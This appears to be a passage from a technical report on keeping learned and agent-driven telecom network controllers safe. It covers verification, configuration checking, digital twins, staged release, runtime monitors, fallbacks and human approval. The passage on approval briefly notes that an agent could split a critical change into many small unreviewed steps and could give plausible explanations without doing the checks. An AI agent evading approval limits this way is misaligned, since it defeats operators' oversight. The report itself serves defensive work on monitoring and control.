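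Telecom regulators instead base reporting on loss of service, so they can learn of an outage whatever caused it. In its proposed *Incident Notification Form*, the British regulator Ofcom asks for the number of users affected, the effect on emergency calls and the root cause if known. The form's examples of root causes include human error, software faults, misconfiguration and signalling storms, in which too many devices contact the network at once. It has no question about AI. An operator could describe a model's decision in the free text, but could also answer the root-cause question with only "software fault".

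An earlier Verizon outage interrupted internet access in the north-eastern United States for 78 minutes. The FCC's *Incident Report* notes that US rules did not require companies to report internet outages at the time, so the FCC had to rely on its own investigation.

*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares laws in ten countries and finds that telecom rules take little account of AI. Most of the laws focus on cyberattacks and data protection, and the rules for telecoms, cybersecurity, data protection and AI are minimally coordinated.

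Agarwal and Nene propose adding AI to India's existing telecom rules. Operators would have to report high-risk AI incidents to an existing body, such as the telecom regulator TRAI, which would keep an anonymised database. Companies that reported in good faith could be protected from liability, and a trial could be run first under the law's provision for regulatory sandboxes. They also want India's certification of telecom equipment, which now covers areas such as electrical safety and interference, to include tests of how robust AI functions are.

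Such a system would need a sensible threshold, because their definition of an incident is broad enough to include a translation error on a help line. A six-hour deadline would work for a first notice, but a later report should address whether AI was to blame, after engineers have checked the logs. Optus needed more than six hours just to find out how to restore service, and establishing whether a model's decision was to blame could take weeks.

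### Operators' figures on benefits

Operators publish figures on how much automation has helped them. *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%* (Tomás, 2026) reports one such claim from Elisa, a Finnish operator. Nokia, which sells network equipment and software, says in a case study that Elisa began automating 15 years ago and has since reduced "customer-impacting incidents" by 80%.

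An 80% reduction over 15 years averages about 10% a year. Elisa also moved from 3G to 4G and 5G during that time, and replacing old equipment may have prevented many faults. The early automation was simple. Nokia's *The game changer* describes how an Elisa manager introduced a mobile-based system that let field staff manage their own tasks, before smartphones were common. Conventional automation probably deserves much of the credit given to AI in the headline.

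Part of the improvement may also be recovery from an unusually bad period, if the baseline dates from around 2008. Elisa's network was in poor condition that year, with increasing incidents, many dropped calls and complaints that regularly reached the Finnish press. Nokia's case study does not define a customer-impacting incident or give the number of these incidents before and after.

Elisa also has a commercial interest in the figure. One of its executives told Ericsson that Elisa Polystar, its automation business for telecom operators, has more than 100 customers. Elisa IndustrIQ's sales page, *Telecoms Expertise*, includes endorsements from other operators. The claim could still be true, since automation can plausibly prevent many small faults, and a company that has used its own product for 15 years has good reason to improve it. But no one can tell from the figure how much trained models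 contributed.

Incident counts can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose an operator has 100 small incidents a year, each causing 10,000 lost user hours, for a total of 1 million. Automation then prevents 80 of them, but one of the remaining 20 is a nationwide outage that cuts off 2 million customers for six hours. The number of incidents has fallen by 80%, but the total loss has risen about twelvefold, to 12.2 million user hours. The Optus outage shows that automation can cause such an event.

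An operator could get better evidence by switching on a learned controller in some areas, leaving similar areas unchanged and comparing user hours lost per customer. This could show the effect on everyday faults within months, but nationwide outages are so rare that the trial would probably have to run for decades to include enough of them.

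## Checks before a decision reaches the network

Operators can't wait decades for nationwide outages to show whether a controller is safe, so they need to find faults before it acts. They can prove that a trained model obeys a rule, check the settings that a change would produce, try the change on a copy of the network, and release a new controller gradually. The research on proofs covers learned controllers, but mostly ones built for tasks other than running a telecom network. Nearly all the evidence on the other three practices comes from conventional automation and ordinary configuration changes.

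### Proving a rule about a learned controller

Formal verification checks a controller on every input in a stated range, whereas testing checks it only on chosen examples. An engineer writes down a property, such as "never send traffic to a link reported as down". A program called a solver then either proves that no input in the range breaks the property or returns a counterexample, which is an input that does.

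Take an invented controller with a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. It decides what share of the traffic to put on link A. The input *s* is 1 if link A is reported as up and 0 if it is reported as down, and *h* is the load on the other link as a fraction of its capacity:

share on A = max(0, 0.6*s* + 0.2*h* − 0.1).

To check the property, the solver sets *s* to 0 and looks at two cases. If 0.2*h* − 0.1 is zero or less, the share is zero and the property holds. Otherwise the share is 0.2*h* − 0.1, which is positive whenever the other link is more than half full. The solver returns the counterexample *h* = 1, where the controller sends 10% of the traffic to a dead link. A test run in light traffic, with the other link no more than half full, would have missed this failure. If training had produced −0.2 instead of −0.1, the share would be zero for every *h* from 0 to 1, and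 the solver would have proved the property.

Every neuron of this kind has two cases, so a model with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations in groups, but solving time still grows steeply with model size.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool that joins copies of a model together to check several decisions in a row. The researchers tested it on Aurora, among other systems. Aurora is a learned controller with 48 neurons that sets how fast a computer sends data. Within seconds, whiRL found that Aurora could keep cutting its rate to the minimum on a nearly perfect connection. The researchers also used whiRL to check whether Aurora would eventually slow down under heavy packet loss. The solver took seconds to check up to three decisions in a row and hours to check seven or eight, and it had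 not finished nine after 24 hours. The researchers had to replace part of Aurora's design to suit the solver and then retrain it, so the original may not have the same faults.

If a solver finds no violation in a controller's first eight decisions, there could still be one at the ninth. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addresses this by searching for sequences of a fixed length that end in a violation and start in any state, including states the controller may never reach. Any longer run that ends in a violation must finish with such a sequence, so if the solver finds none, the property holds however long the controller runs. If the solver finds one that might never arise in practice, the result is inconclusive and it has to try longer sequences.

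The newest work compares two copies of the same model that receive slightly different inputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* to check, among other things, whether a small measurement error can drastically change a decision. One system they studied, CMARS, divides a base station's radio capacity among slices. In a lightly loaded cell, changing its inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one slice's allocation from 3 units to 29 out of 30. The gain at that point, in the sense used for the two-link controller, is very high, and ordinary tests would find it only by chance.

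| Model and year of test | Size | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2021 | 48 neurons | seconds for one decision, over 24 hours for nine in a row |
| Pensieve (chooses video quality), 2021 | 384 neurons | seconds for two decisions in a row, about an hour for eight |
| CMARS, 2026 | two layers of 32 neurons | one of three solvers answered every query within 600 seconds |
| Pensieve, 2026 | 27,142 or 103,174 parameters | most queries within 600 seconds on part of the input range, many unanswered on the full range |

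The smaller Pensieve model performed almost as well as the larger one and left about 45% fewer queries unanswered, which is a good reason to use the smallest model that performs well enough. Some properties that held at one stage of Pensieve's training no longer held after more training, so an operator would have to repeat the proof whenever it retrains a model.

The range of inputs matters as much as the size. For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues proved three properties with each input limited to 70% of its range. On the full range, one solver found violations of all three properties, and the other two solvers ran out of time. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so 70% of each range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. The proofs were correct but did not cover the unusual conditions in which the controller misbehaved.

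Learned traffic engineering systems take far more inputs than the models in the table, which have between 9 and 30. DOTE reads twelve demand matrices, which contain about 119,000 numbers for a backbone of 100 nodes. For radio networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) finds that direct proofs about trained xApps are less developed than proofs about simplified versions of them. *Canopy* (2024) builds the check into training, because congestion controllers trained only for performance can break basic requirements in the worst case.

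A proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and it assumes the inputs are correct. A controller proven never to use a link reported as down can still use a broken link reported as up. Wrong inputs are a common problem in conventional traffic engineering. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of major outages at a large cloud provider and traced more than a third of them to wrong inputs to the controller.

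### Checking the settings before a change

A configuration checker examines the proposed change, whether an engineer, a script or a language-model agent wrote it. The checker reads the settings of every router, works out the forwarding tables they would produce, and follows the path from each source to each destination.

Suppose routers A, B and C form a triangle. Router B serves a block of addresses called b. Router C serves two blocks, c1 for homes and c2 for a hospital. An engineer wants to shut down the link between A and C for maintenance and expects the traffic to go through B instead. For safety, B announces to A only the blocks on an approved list. The list contains b and c1, but the hospital joined later and nobody added c2.

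| Destination | Router A's path now | Router A's path after the change |
|---|---|---|
| b | A to B | A to B |
| c1 | A to C | A to B to C |
| c2 | A to C | none |

The checker removes the link from its model and recalculates what each router announces to its neighbours. Router A used to receive the route to c2 directly from C, and now no router announces c2 to A. The checker reports that customers behind A would lose their connection to the hospital, and the engineer can trace the fault to B's list, which omits c2. The omission did no harm while the direct link was up. An engineer who tested the detour by contacting a home in c1 would have concluded that it worked.

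Checkers find many such errors in real networks. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper on the checker Batfish, describes many violations in the settings of two large university networks. The operators confirmed most of them as errors and fixed several within a day. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can now analyse networks of thousands of nodes within minutes.

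A full check that takes minutes is fast enough for most configuration work. Figures in *RoutingBench* (2026) for one global cloud network add up to about 43 configuration changes a day, or one every 33 minutes. A traffic-engineering controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an xApp can act every 10 milliseconds. For systems this fast, an operator could run the full check on the range of settings they are allowed to use, but not on every decision.

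A thorough check also covers link failures, but testing each combination separately soon becomes impractical. A network with 1,000 links has 499,500 possible pairs of failed links. Some checkers instead treat the failures as unknowns and have a solver consider them all together, which works well only if the model of the network is efficient. In Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), *Self-evolving network verifiers*, two AI coding agents each wrote an extension for the same routing feature. Both extensions gave the same answers, but on a network of 18 routers, one took 0.16 seconds to prove that all destinations stay reachable after any single link failure, while the other had not finished after 20 minutes.

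The model can also be wrong, because router makers' software departs from the published standards and its behaviour can change with minor updates. Protogeros and colleagues cite a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using checkers was that the tools didn't support the features their networks run. They had the coding agents add three missing features, at $19 to $42 per attempt, and correct the model wherever it disagreed with emulated routers or with Batfish. In every run, after the model had passed all the existing tests, a second agent wrote new ones and the model failed some of them. The models eventually passed every test, but this doesn't prove that they match real routers.

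A reachability check ignores how much traffic each link carries, even with a perfect model. In the two-route example, every destination still had a path when the controller overloaded the southern route. A check of Optus's settings would have revealed the danger only if the model had included both the routers' default address limit and a flood of addresses arriving from outside.

### Trying the change on a copy of the network

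A digital twin can include traffic and the behaviour of real router software. It can combine several kinds of network copy, because no single kind is both accurate and large. The comparison below comes from Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*.

| Kind of copy | Accuracy | Size of network | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculated from settings | low to medium | large | no traffic |
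| Simulation | medium | medium | needs a network map from another tool |
| Emulation with real router software | high | small | needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical laboratory | highest | smallest | covers little of the network |

The twin must copy different things to reproduce different failures. For a routing error, it needs the same settings and software versions as the live network. For an overload, it also needs realistic traffic. For oscillations and retry storms, it needs the delays in the control loop and the way phones and apps retry. A twin of the Optus network would probably have needed the incoming routes too, because identical routers receiving ordinary announcements from neighbouring networks would have run normally.

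The twin also has to stay up to date. An outdated one led to bad choices in the simulated dispute over transmit power and could mislead engineers who test radio applications for conflicts.

According to Outshift by Cisco, the equipment maker's innovation unit, a routine configuration change at the Swiss operator Swisscom passed all the standard laboratory tests and then disrupted service. In a later trial, the two companies recreated the change in a digital twin run by AI agents, which flagged the misconfiguration. After the companies corrected it, all the tests passed. This is the companies' own account, and Cisco has an interest in promoting the product. The companies also knew the change was faulty before the trial began, so the trial shows that the system could catch this error but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

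Aether, a system from Auge and colleagues at Cisco and Swisscom, uses language-model agents to read the purpose of a change, plan tests and run them with tools such as Batfish and a traffic simulator. It does not yet include emulation. The researchers built a laboratory replica of a large internet provider's network, with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of settings, and replayed two changes that had caused incidents. One had created a routing loop, and the other had sent half of the affected traffic to a router that had no route for it.

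Aether rejected the faulty version of both changes in every run and took less than seven minutes on average. Its precision, the share of rejected changes that were faulty, was 57% for the loop and 90% for the missing route. In eight synthetic scenarios, it caught 94% of faulty changes with a precision of 64%.

These precision figures are less impressive than they look, because half of the changes in the synthetic scenarios were faulty and a system that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Aether caught 94% of the faulty changes at a precision of 64%, which means it also rejected about 53% of the good ones. If the tests on the replica had the same balance, it rejected about three-quarters of the good versions in the loop case. Most of an operator's changes are presumably fine. If one in 50 were faulty and Aether performed as it did in the synthetic scenarios, fewer than 4% of the changes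 it rejected would be faulty, and engineers might start to ignore it.

Precision rose to 100% for both incidents when the researchers counted only the test aimed at the main fault, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which test that was. Many false alarms came from an agent that wrote or read database queries incorrectly. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

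Aether did worst on the synthetic scenario most like the hospital example, missing 40% of the faulty changes when maintenance exposed an error on a backup path. A configuration checker that compares every destination before and after a change doesn't depend on an agent choosing the right test.

### Shadow running and staged release

A new controller can then run in shadow mode. It receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the old controller still controls the network. Engineers compare the two sets of decisions and investigate large differences. Live measurements include noise, gaps and errors that a digital twin may lack.

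CrossCheck is conventional software that compares a controller's inputs with traffic counts from the routers. Krentsel and colleagues ran it in shadow mode for four weeks on a cloud provider's live backbone. It raised no false alarms and detected the only known case of wrong inputs in that period. Four weeks of live data are good evidence about false alarms, but a single incident can't show how often the program would miss wrong inputs. The researchers tested that in simulations, where it detected every error of 5% or more in the traffic estimates.

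Shadow running is less informative about a controller than about a checker, because a controller's decisions are meant to change the network. The two-link controller with late measurements would look sensible in shadow. It would recommend moving traffic from the fuller link to the emptier one, but the traffic would not be moved, so the swings would never start.

The operator therefore has to let the controller act, starting with a small part of the network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the usual order in network operations as validation, phased deployment and then monitoring, with rollback if necessary. Suppose an operator has 10 million customers spread evenly over its base stations, and a change immediately cuts off everyone it reaches. Releasing the change to 1% of the stations cuts off 100,000 people. If engineers need an hour to reverse it, customers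 lose 100,000 user hours of service, compared with 10 million after a full release.

Rare faults are harder to catch in a small release. Suppose the new controller fails only in a combination of conditions that each station meets once in ten years on average, independently of the others. If *p* is the share of stations released, *N* the number of stations and *r* the daily rate per station, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* days is

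e^(−*pNrt*).

| Share released | Customers a bad change reaches | Average wait for the first rare failure | Wait for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 37 days | 109 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 3.7 days | 11 days |
| 100% | 10 million | 9 hours | 26 hours |

A one-week trial at 1% has an 83% chance of missing this fault, which would then hit two or three stations a day after full release. The 1% stage mainly catches obvious faults, so it makes sense to keep it short and wait longer at 10%. Also, if the first 100 stations are all in quiet rural areas, the trial may never include the conditions that cause trouble in a city centre.

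A small release contains the damage only if the rest of the network doesn't depend on the part that changed. In one outage that Krentsel and colleagues describe, engineers had updated only some of the regional programs that report which links are available. A bug made these programs send their reports before all the routers had responded. A central program combined the regional reports into a network map that was missing about a third of the available capacity. The traffic-engineering controller then squeezed traffic onto the links on that map, which caused congestion. Its safety checks would have rejected an empty map or one with an empty region, but this map showed some capacity in every region.

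### Failures that pass all four checks

Some faults appear only when a controller runs most of the network. In the two-link example with late measurements, the swings die away if the gain is below 0.5. Suppose a new controller with a gain of 0.7 manages a share *p* of the traffic and the rest stays where it is. The effective gain is 0.7*p*. In trials with 1% and 10% of the traffic, it is 0.007 and 0.07, so the load settles smoothly both times. The controller becomes unstable once it manages more than about 71% of the traffic.

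The earlier checks would also pass this controller. A solver could prove that it never uses a link reported as down and never moves more than 70% of the difference in load. Both links reach every destination, so a configuration checker would find nothing wrong. A digital twin that supplied measurements without delay would show the load settling within a few steps. A shadow test would miss the problem too, because the controller moves no traffic in shadow mode.

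An extra stage at 50% would give a warning. The effective gain there is 0.35, so the load would swing, but each swing would be smaller than the last. Engineers would have to look at how the load changes from one step to the next, because its average would look normal.

Every check can also miss rare traffic. If a dangerous surge occurs once every two years on average, a four-week shadow run has about a 4% chance of including it. More rollout stages don't help much, because a nationwide surge is just as rare when the rollout is at 1% as when it is at 100%. A proof could cover the surge, but solvers most often run out of time when the input range is wide enough to include it. A twin reproduces only the traffic that engineers give it. A worst-case search like LENS can suggest more traffic patterns to try, but the operator also needs limits and a fallback that work while the controller is running.

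## Limits and fallback while a controller is running

Limiting what a controller may do can contain a bad decision that nobody foresaw. If software may move only a small share of the traffic at a time, a model that responds badly to a rare surge can do little damage before engineers notice. Such limits also work on hand-written optimisers, and most practical experience with them comes from conventional automation. Most methods designed for learned controllers, such as monitors that hand control to a simpler program, have run only in simulations and on emulated links.

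### Caps, waiting times and capacity floors

The two-link controller with late measurements illustrates the effect of a cap. With a gain of 0.7, its swings grew until it assigned one link more traffic than the link could carry. Now suppose it may move at most 0.5 Gbit/s per step, so the difference *d* between the links changes by at most 1. If *d* is again 2 at the first two steps, it then goes through the values

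1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1

and repeats them for ever. The controller never settles, but each link carries between 5.5 and 6.5 Gbit/s and drops nothing. Doubling the cap would double the swings.

The cap also slows necessary moves. Suppose each link carries 6 Gbit/s and a fault cuts the first link's capacity to 4 Gbit/s. Moving the excess 2 Gbit/s takes four steps, or 20 minutes if the controller acts every five minutes, and the link drops traffic until the last step. The operator could lift the cap after any fault report, but a false report would then allow the large moves the cap is meant to prevent.

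A minimum waiting time can stop the swings altogether. If the two-link controller acts only at every second step, its one-step-old measurement already includes the effect of its last move. The difference then shrinks as it did without any delay, but over twice as many steps. The operator has to know how late the measurements are, because if they are two steps late, a controller that acts at every second step is still one move behind, and the swings grow again.

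A capacity floor is the minimum amount of equipment that automation must leave in service. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 100 requests per second and together receive 6,000. Health-checking software marks 50 as failed. If it removes all 50, the remaining servers each receive 120 requests per second and may crash one after another. With a floor of 75 servers, the software removes only 25 and keeps sending requests to the other 25 it marked.

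The floor prevents a needless collapse if the health checks are wrong, as some were in Amazon's 2025 outage. But if the checks are right, a third of all requests go to broken servers and fail. Without the floor, only a sixth would fail, provided the 50 working servers rejected the excess requests instead of crashing. The floor is therefore most useful where health checks are unreliable or where overloaded servers crash.

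Controllers also have to share one minimum for how much equipment stays in service. If two energy-saving programs may each switch off 10% of a region's cells, together they can switch off 20%. Each of Optus's 90 routers disconnected itself without checking how many others already had. A router could request permission from a central program first, but the operator would have to decide whether routers that can't reach that program must all stay connected, including any in real danger, or may all disconnect.

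### Route flap damping: a safeguard that delayed recovery

Other safeguards react to how often something changes. Route flap damping, a form of conventional automation from the 1990s, deals with links that keep failing and recovering. Such links make routers withdraw and re-announce the same routes through BGP, and every change creates work for routers elsewhere. With damping, a router adds penalty points to a route each time the route changes and ignores it once the total passes a threshold. The total decays over time, and the router accepts the route again once the total is low enough.

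*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao et al., 2002) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that damping could also suppress stable routes. When a link fails, routers try other paths to the same destination, many of which depend on the broken link. The routers announce and discard these paths one by one, so a distant router can receive a burst of changes from a single failure.

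Under common settings, a change of path adds 500 points and a withdrawal adds 1,000. The router ignores the route above 2,000 points and accepts it again at 750, and the total halves every 15 minutes. Suppose one failure produces four changes of path and then a withdrawal, all within a minute:

4 × 500 + 1,000 = 3,000 points.

The total halves every 15 minutes, so it takes 30 minutes to fall to 750. If engineers repair the link after two minutes, the router ignores a working route for almost half an hour, and customers with no other route stay cut off. Mao and colleagues found that a route withdrawn and re-announced just once could remain suppressed for up to an hour under the settings then recommended by RIPE, a forum of European network operators.

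Well-connected networks suffered most, because more alternative paths mean more changes per failure. In 2006, RIPE's routing group advised providers not to use damping. Later measurements suggested that a much higher threshold would still suppress the worst routes without affecting normal recovery. In 2013 and 2014, RIPE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, recommended a threshold of at least 6,000 points for operators who wanted damping. With that threshold, the router in the example would keep the route. A route that disappeared every two minutes would still exceed the threshold at its ninth withdrawal, 16 minutes after the first.

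The original settings treated many changes as a sign of an unstable route, although recovery from a single fault also produces many changes. A monitor for a learned controller could fail in the same way if it intervened whenever the controller's output changed quickly, because it would then intervene after a fibre cut, when the controller has good reason to move traffic.

### When to hand over to a fallback

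Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) made an early case for monitors that replace a learned controller when it seems unsure. They used Pensieve, the model that chooses video quality. Pensieve did better than simple rules on networks like those in its training, but worse on different ones. The researchers tried three warning signals:

- the inputs look unlike the training data;
- several models, trained from different random starting points, choose different actions;
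- several such models predict different scores for the same situation.

When a signal was strong enough, control switched to a simple rule based on how much video the player had stored. The researchers called their results preliminary but concluded that a system needs this kind of handover to benefit from learning without giving up safety.

Each signal can miss some failures or raise false alarms. In the earlier example with flows A and B, an input check would catch B's jump to 8 Gbit/s, because B never exceeded 3 in training. A check that looked at each flow separately would miss ordinary volumes in an unfamiliar arrangement, like those that LENS found. Comparing the models' actions can cause false alarms, because two models could divide A and B differently and both get the best possible score. Comparing their predicted scores avoids that problem, but models trained on the same data may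 all make the same wrong prediction.

An operator can also compare the controller's predictions with the results. If the controller expects the busiest link to be 60% full and the routers report 90%, something is wrong, whatever the cause. But customers may already have noticed the problem by then.

How sensitive the monitor should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the chance that the controller will do badly if it stays in charge, *L* the loss that a handover would then prevent, and *c* the cost of an unnecessary handover. Handing over is worthwhile if

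*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Suppose customers lose 100 user hours in an unnecessary handover because the fallback is less efficient, and would lose 9,900 from a bad decision. The monitor should hand over to the fallback as soon as *p*, the probability of a bad decision, exceeds 1%, even though 99 out of 100 handovers at that threshold are unnecessary. With a poor fallback that loses 1,100 user hours per unnecessary handover, the threshold rises to 10%.

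The small harms from false alarms add up when the controller acts often. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a traffic-engineering controller's 288 daily decisions and each handover lasts an hour, the fallback runs about 12% of the time. At 100 user hours each, the false handovers total about 105,000 user hours a year. The monitor would have to prevent about eleven bad decisions a year to make up for that.

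The handover itself can disturb the network, because the two methods may choose very different paths and switching between them moves a lot of traffic at once. If the warning signal hovers around the threshold, the monitor could also keep switching control back and forth, like the two applications that kept turning a cell off and on. Using two thresholds helps prevent this. For example, the fallback could take over when the signal rises above 0.8 and return control only after it has stayed below 0.5 for half an hour.

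The fallback also needs regular use, because a program that runs once a year may contain faults that nobody has found. Ideally, the fallback should not depend on the same measurements as the model, because a conventional optimiser that receives the same false link report may make the same mistake.

### Rules that correct individual decisions

A full handover gives up the learned controller's advantages until the fallback returns control. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) describe a narrower method, ReGuard, which corrects only decisions that match a known kind of mistake. They tested it on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve; Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds. None of them runs a telecom network, but Park's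 task is similar to load balancing in a mobile core.

ReGuard first searches for scenarios in which the controller does much worse than necessary. For a scenario *e*, it measures the regret,

*R*(*e*) = *J*ref(*e*) − *J*model(*e*),

where *J*model is the controller's total score and *J*ref is the score of a good reference method under the same conditions. If a link fails completely and every method does badly, the regret is small and the search moves on. LENS uses a similar score for a single traffic matrix, but a ReGuard scenario unfolds over time. The search program, which also uses reinforcement learning, sees how the controller has responded so far and then chooses the next link speed or the next job.

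The best possible result usually takes too much computation to find, so the researchers compared each controller with a simpler reference. Sage's reference was whichever of three conventional methods did best in that scenario. Park's was the best of three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. For Pensieve, a program given the download speeds in advance tried every combination of video qualities over a short stretch. A perfect method would do at least as well as these references, so the regret that ReGuard finds is a lower limit on the controller's worst-case regret. The search can't find a failure that the controller shares with all the reference methods.

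In one scenario, the link speed fell from 150 to 5 Mbit/s, and Sage cut the amount of data it allowed in transit from 261 packets to 11. Sage took nine seconds to get back to half its earlier level, while BBR, a conventional method, took 50 milliseconds. Park's main mistake was to favour one slow server. In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Park sent 76% of jobs to that server, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. Under ordinary workloads, it sent 6% of jobs there.

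To write its rules, ReGuard compares what the controller and the reference did at each step of the bad scenarios. It labels a situation "back off" if the controller was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. It then looks for simple conditions that predict these labels, with thresholds based on the controller's normal inputs. One rule for Park marks a decision as risky if all of the following are true:

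- the job is smaller than three-quarters of normal jobs;
- the load is uneven across the servers;
- slow server 1 has a backlog;
- fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job.

Other rules then list the servers Park may use, and the job goes to whichever of them Park ranks highest. For Sage, a matching rule raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step. If no rule matches, the controller's decision stands.

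After writing the rules, the researchers searched again for scenarios in which the protected controller failed, added them to the evidence and learned a new set of rules from the combined evidence. The table shows the average performance lost compared with the reference.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Bad cases, no protection | Bad cases after one round | Bad cases after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
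| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 33.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |

In a separate comparison of search methods, ReGuard found an average loss of 43.5% for Park, while the best rival method found 7.1%. ReGuard's advantage was much smaller for Sage, where the best rival, random search, found an average loss of 40.7%.

Pensieve's results use a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a factor of ten. The average gap fell from 4.84 to 1.24 over three rounds, a reduction by a factor of about 4,000. The gap in ordinary conditions was 1.09. But some of the scenarios were extreme. In one, the link carried only 0.001 Mbit/s, while the lowest video quality needs 0.3 Mbit/s.

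The rules did not measurably reduce performance in ordinary conditions. They reduced the small remaining gap by 19% to 36%, which for Park is only about 0.1 percentage points. Retraining the controllers on bad scenarios made this gap up to 24% larger for Pensieve, 81% larger for Park and about 15 times larger for Sage. Checking the rules took some extra time. Sage's decisions used about half of the 10 milliseconds available, up from 41% without the rules.

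The rules protected less well against some scenarios from other search methods. The first round of rules removed between 68% and 99% of the gap on four sets of these scenarios, but only 22% for Pensieve and 36% for Park on scenarios from another method, Indago. The ordinary conditions were recorded traffic and workloads of known kinds, so the tests don't measure how often a rule would wrongly step in under conditions that are neither ordinary nor among the bad scenarios.

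ReGuard and an input monitor therefore cover different risks. The monitor can react to any unfamiliar input, but it doesn't predict whether the controller would handle that input well. ReGuard's rules describe situations in which the controller is known to perform badly, so ReGuard doesn't intervene in an unfamiliar situation that no rule covers. An operator could use both, and engineers could read ReGuard's rules to find out what is wrong with the model.

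### Old settings, rollback and separate access

When a controller stops working altogether, failing static gives engineers time to repair it. The amount of time depends on the controller's last settings. In the two-route network, suppose the controller sends all 30 Gbit/s of night-time traffic over the northern route, which can carry 100 Gbit/s. If the controller then stops, customers notice nothing until the evening, when traffic reaches 120 Gbit/s. The northern route then drops 20 Gbit/s, even though the southern route is empty.

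A fixed split of two-thirds north and one-third south could have carried up to 150 Gbit/s. The operator could store this split in the routers and have them switch to it after an hour or two without a controller. It would be less efficient at night, but safe at any normal load while both routes work.

Some old settings become harmful much sooner. If an energy-saving application switches off cells at midnight and then fails, those cells have to switch back on by themselves before the morning rush. After a fibre cut, traffic assigned to the broken route is lost until something reassigns it, so routers need a local rule for using the surviving path. A mast that has lost its connection to the core should stop transmitting at once, because it would otherwise block emergency calls.

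A time limit on using old settings should reflect both how quickly they become harmful and how long engineers need to restore the controller. In 2019, Google's network allowed only a few minutes, which was too short.

Rollback restores settings that worked before a change. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, has an option that makes a device undo a change unless someone confirms it within a set time, ten minutes by default. If a change cuts the connection between the device and the engineer or agent configuring it, they can't send the confirmation, so the device returns to its old settings and becomes reachable again.

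Restoring settings doesn't restore deleted data or prevent a surge when millions of phones reconnect. If engineers have made a useful change since the harmful one, restoring the saved version removes both. A full rollback may also move more traffic than the cap allows in one step, so the operator must decide beforehand whether the cap applies to rollbacks.

The operator of a learned controller must save the model together with the software that prepares its inputs. Otherwise, a restored model could receive data in a format it wasn't trained on and perform worse than the version it replaces. If the problem comes from a change in traffic rather than in the model, the previous version may not have been trained on the new conditions either, so the operator needs to use the fallback instead.

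Engineers can't do any of this if their only route to the equipment is the network that has failed. Separate management access gives them a second route to a control port on each important device, for example over a leased line or another operator's mobile network. The servers that check engineers' passwords, the directory of device addresses and the saved settings must also be reachable by that route. A repair agent's language model must be too, because it may run in a distant data centre.

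Operators can look for hidden dependencies by having engineers block the normal path and try to restore a test router without it. Separate access costs money and gives attackers one more way in, but Optus and Google both had trouble reaching their own tools during their outages.

### Human approval

*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the German operator wants increasingly autonomous networks but is keeping human approval for critical changes. An engineer may know things that the software doesn't, such as plans for a large concert or that a particular link serves a hospital. Approval also gives a second person a chance to stop a harmful change. Nobody had that chance before AT&T's 2024 outage or Amazon's Kiro incident.

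Engineers can't practically approve each decision in a fast control loop. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing the 288 daily decisions of one traffic-engineering controller would take 24 hours. Each decision would also be five minutes old when it took effect, and in the two-link example one extra step of delay halves the range of safe gains. An xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 100 decisions per second, too many for anyone to review individually.

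Engineers can approve limits for these controllers instead of approving each decision. They might allow a model to move up to 5% of the traffic every five minutes and require approval for anything larger. The limits should cover the total change as well as each step, or an agent could make a critical change through twenty small ones that nobody reviews.

Waiting for approval does little harm during planned maintenance, but much more during an outage. If 100,000 customers have no service, a half-hour wait adds 50,000 user-hours of lost service. An operator can reduce the delay by approving some responses in advance, such as returning to settings that worked an hour ago.

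Reviewers may also begin to approve by habit. If an engineer reviews 20 proposals a day and one in 500 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about once every 25 working days, and an engineer who approves everything unread is right 99.8% of the time. Plausible explanations make careful review harder, especially since an agent can name the right cause without making all the necessary checks, as happened in the CTBench tests.

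The right amount of review depends on how much harm a mistake would do, a question that has also come up at the FCC. In *CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups* (2024), the FCC asked CSRIC, its advisory council on communications security and reliability, for three reports on AI during the council's ninth term. The first was to cover threats to networks, the second ethical and practical use, and the third best practices for AI in public-safety networks.

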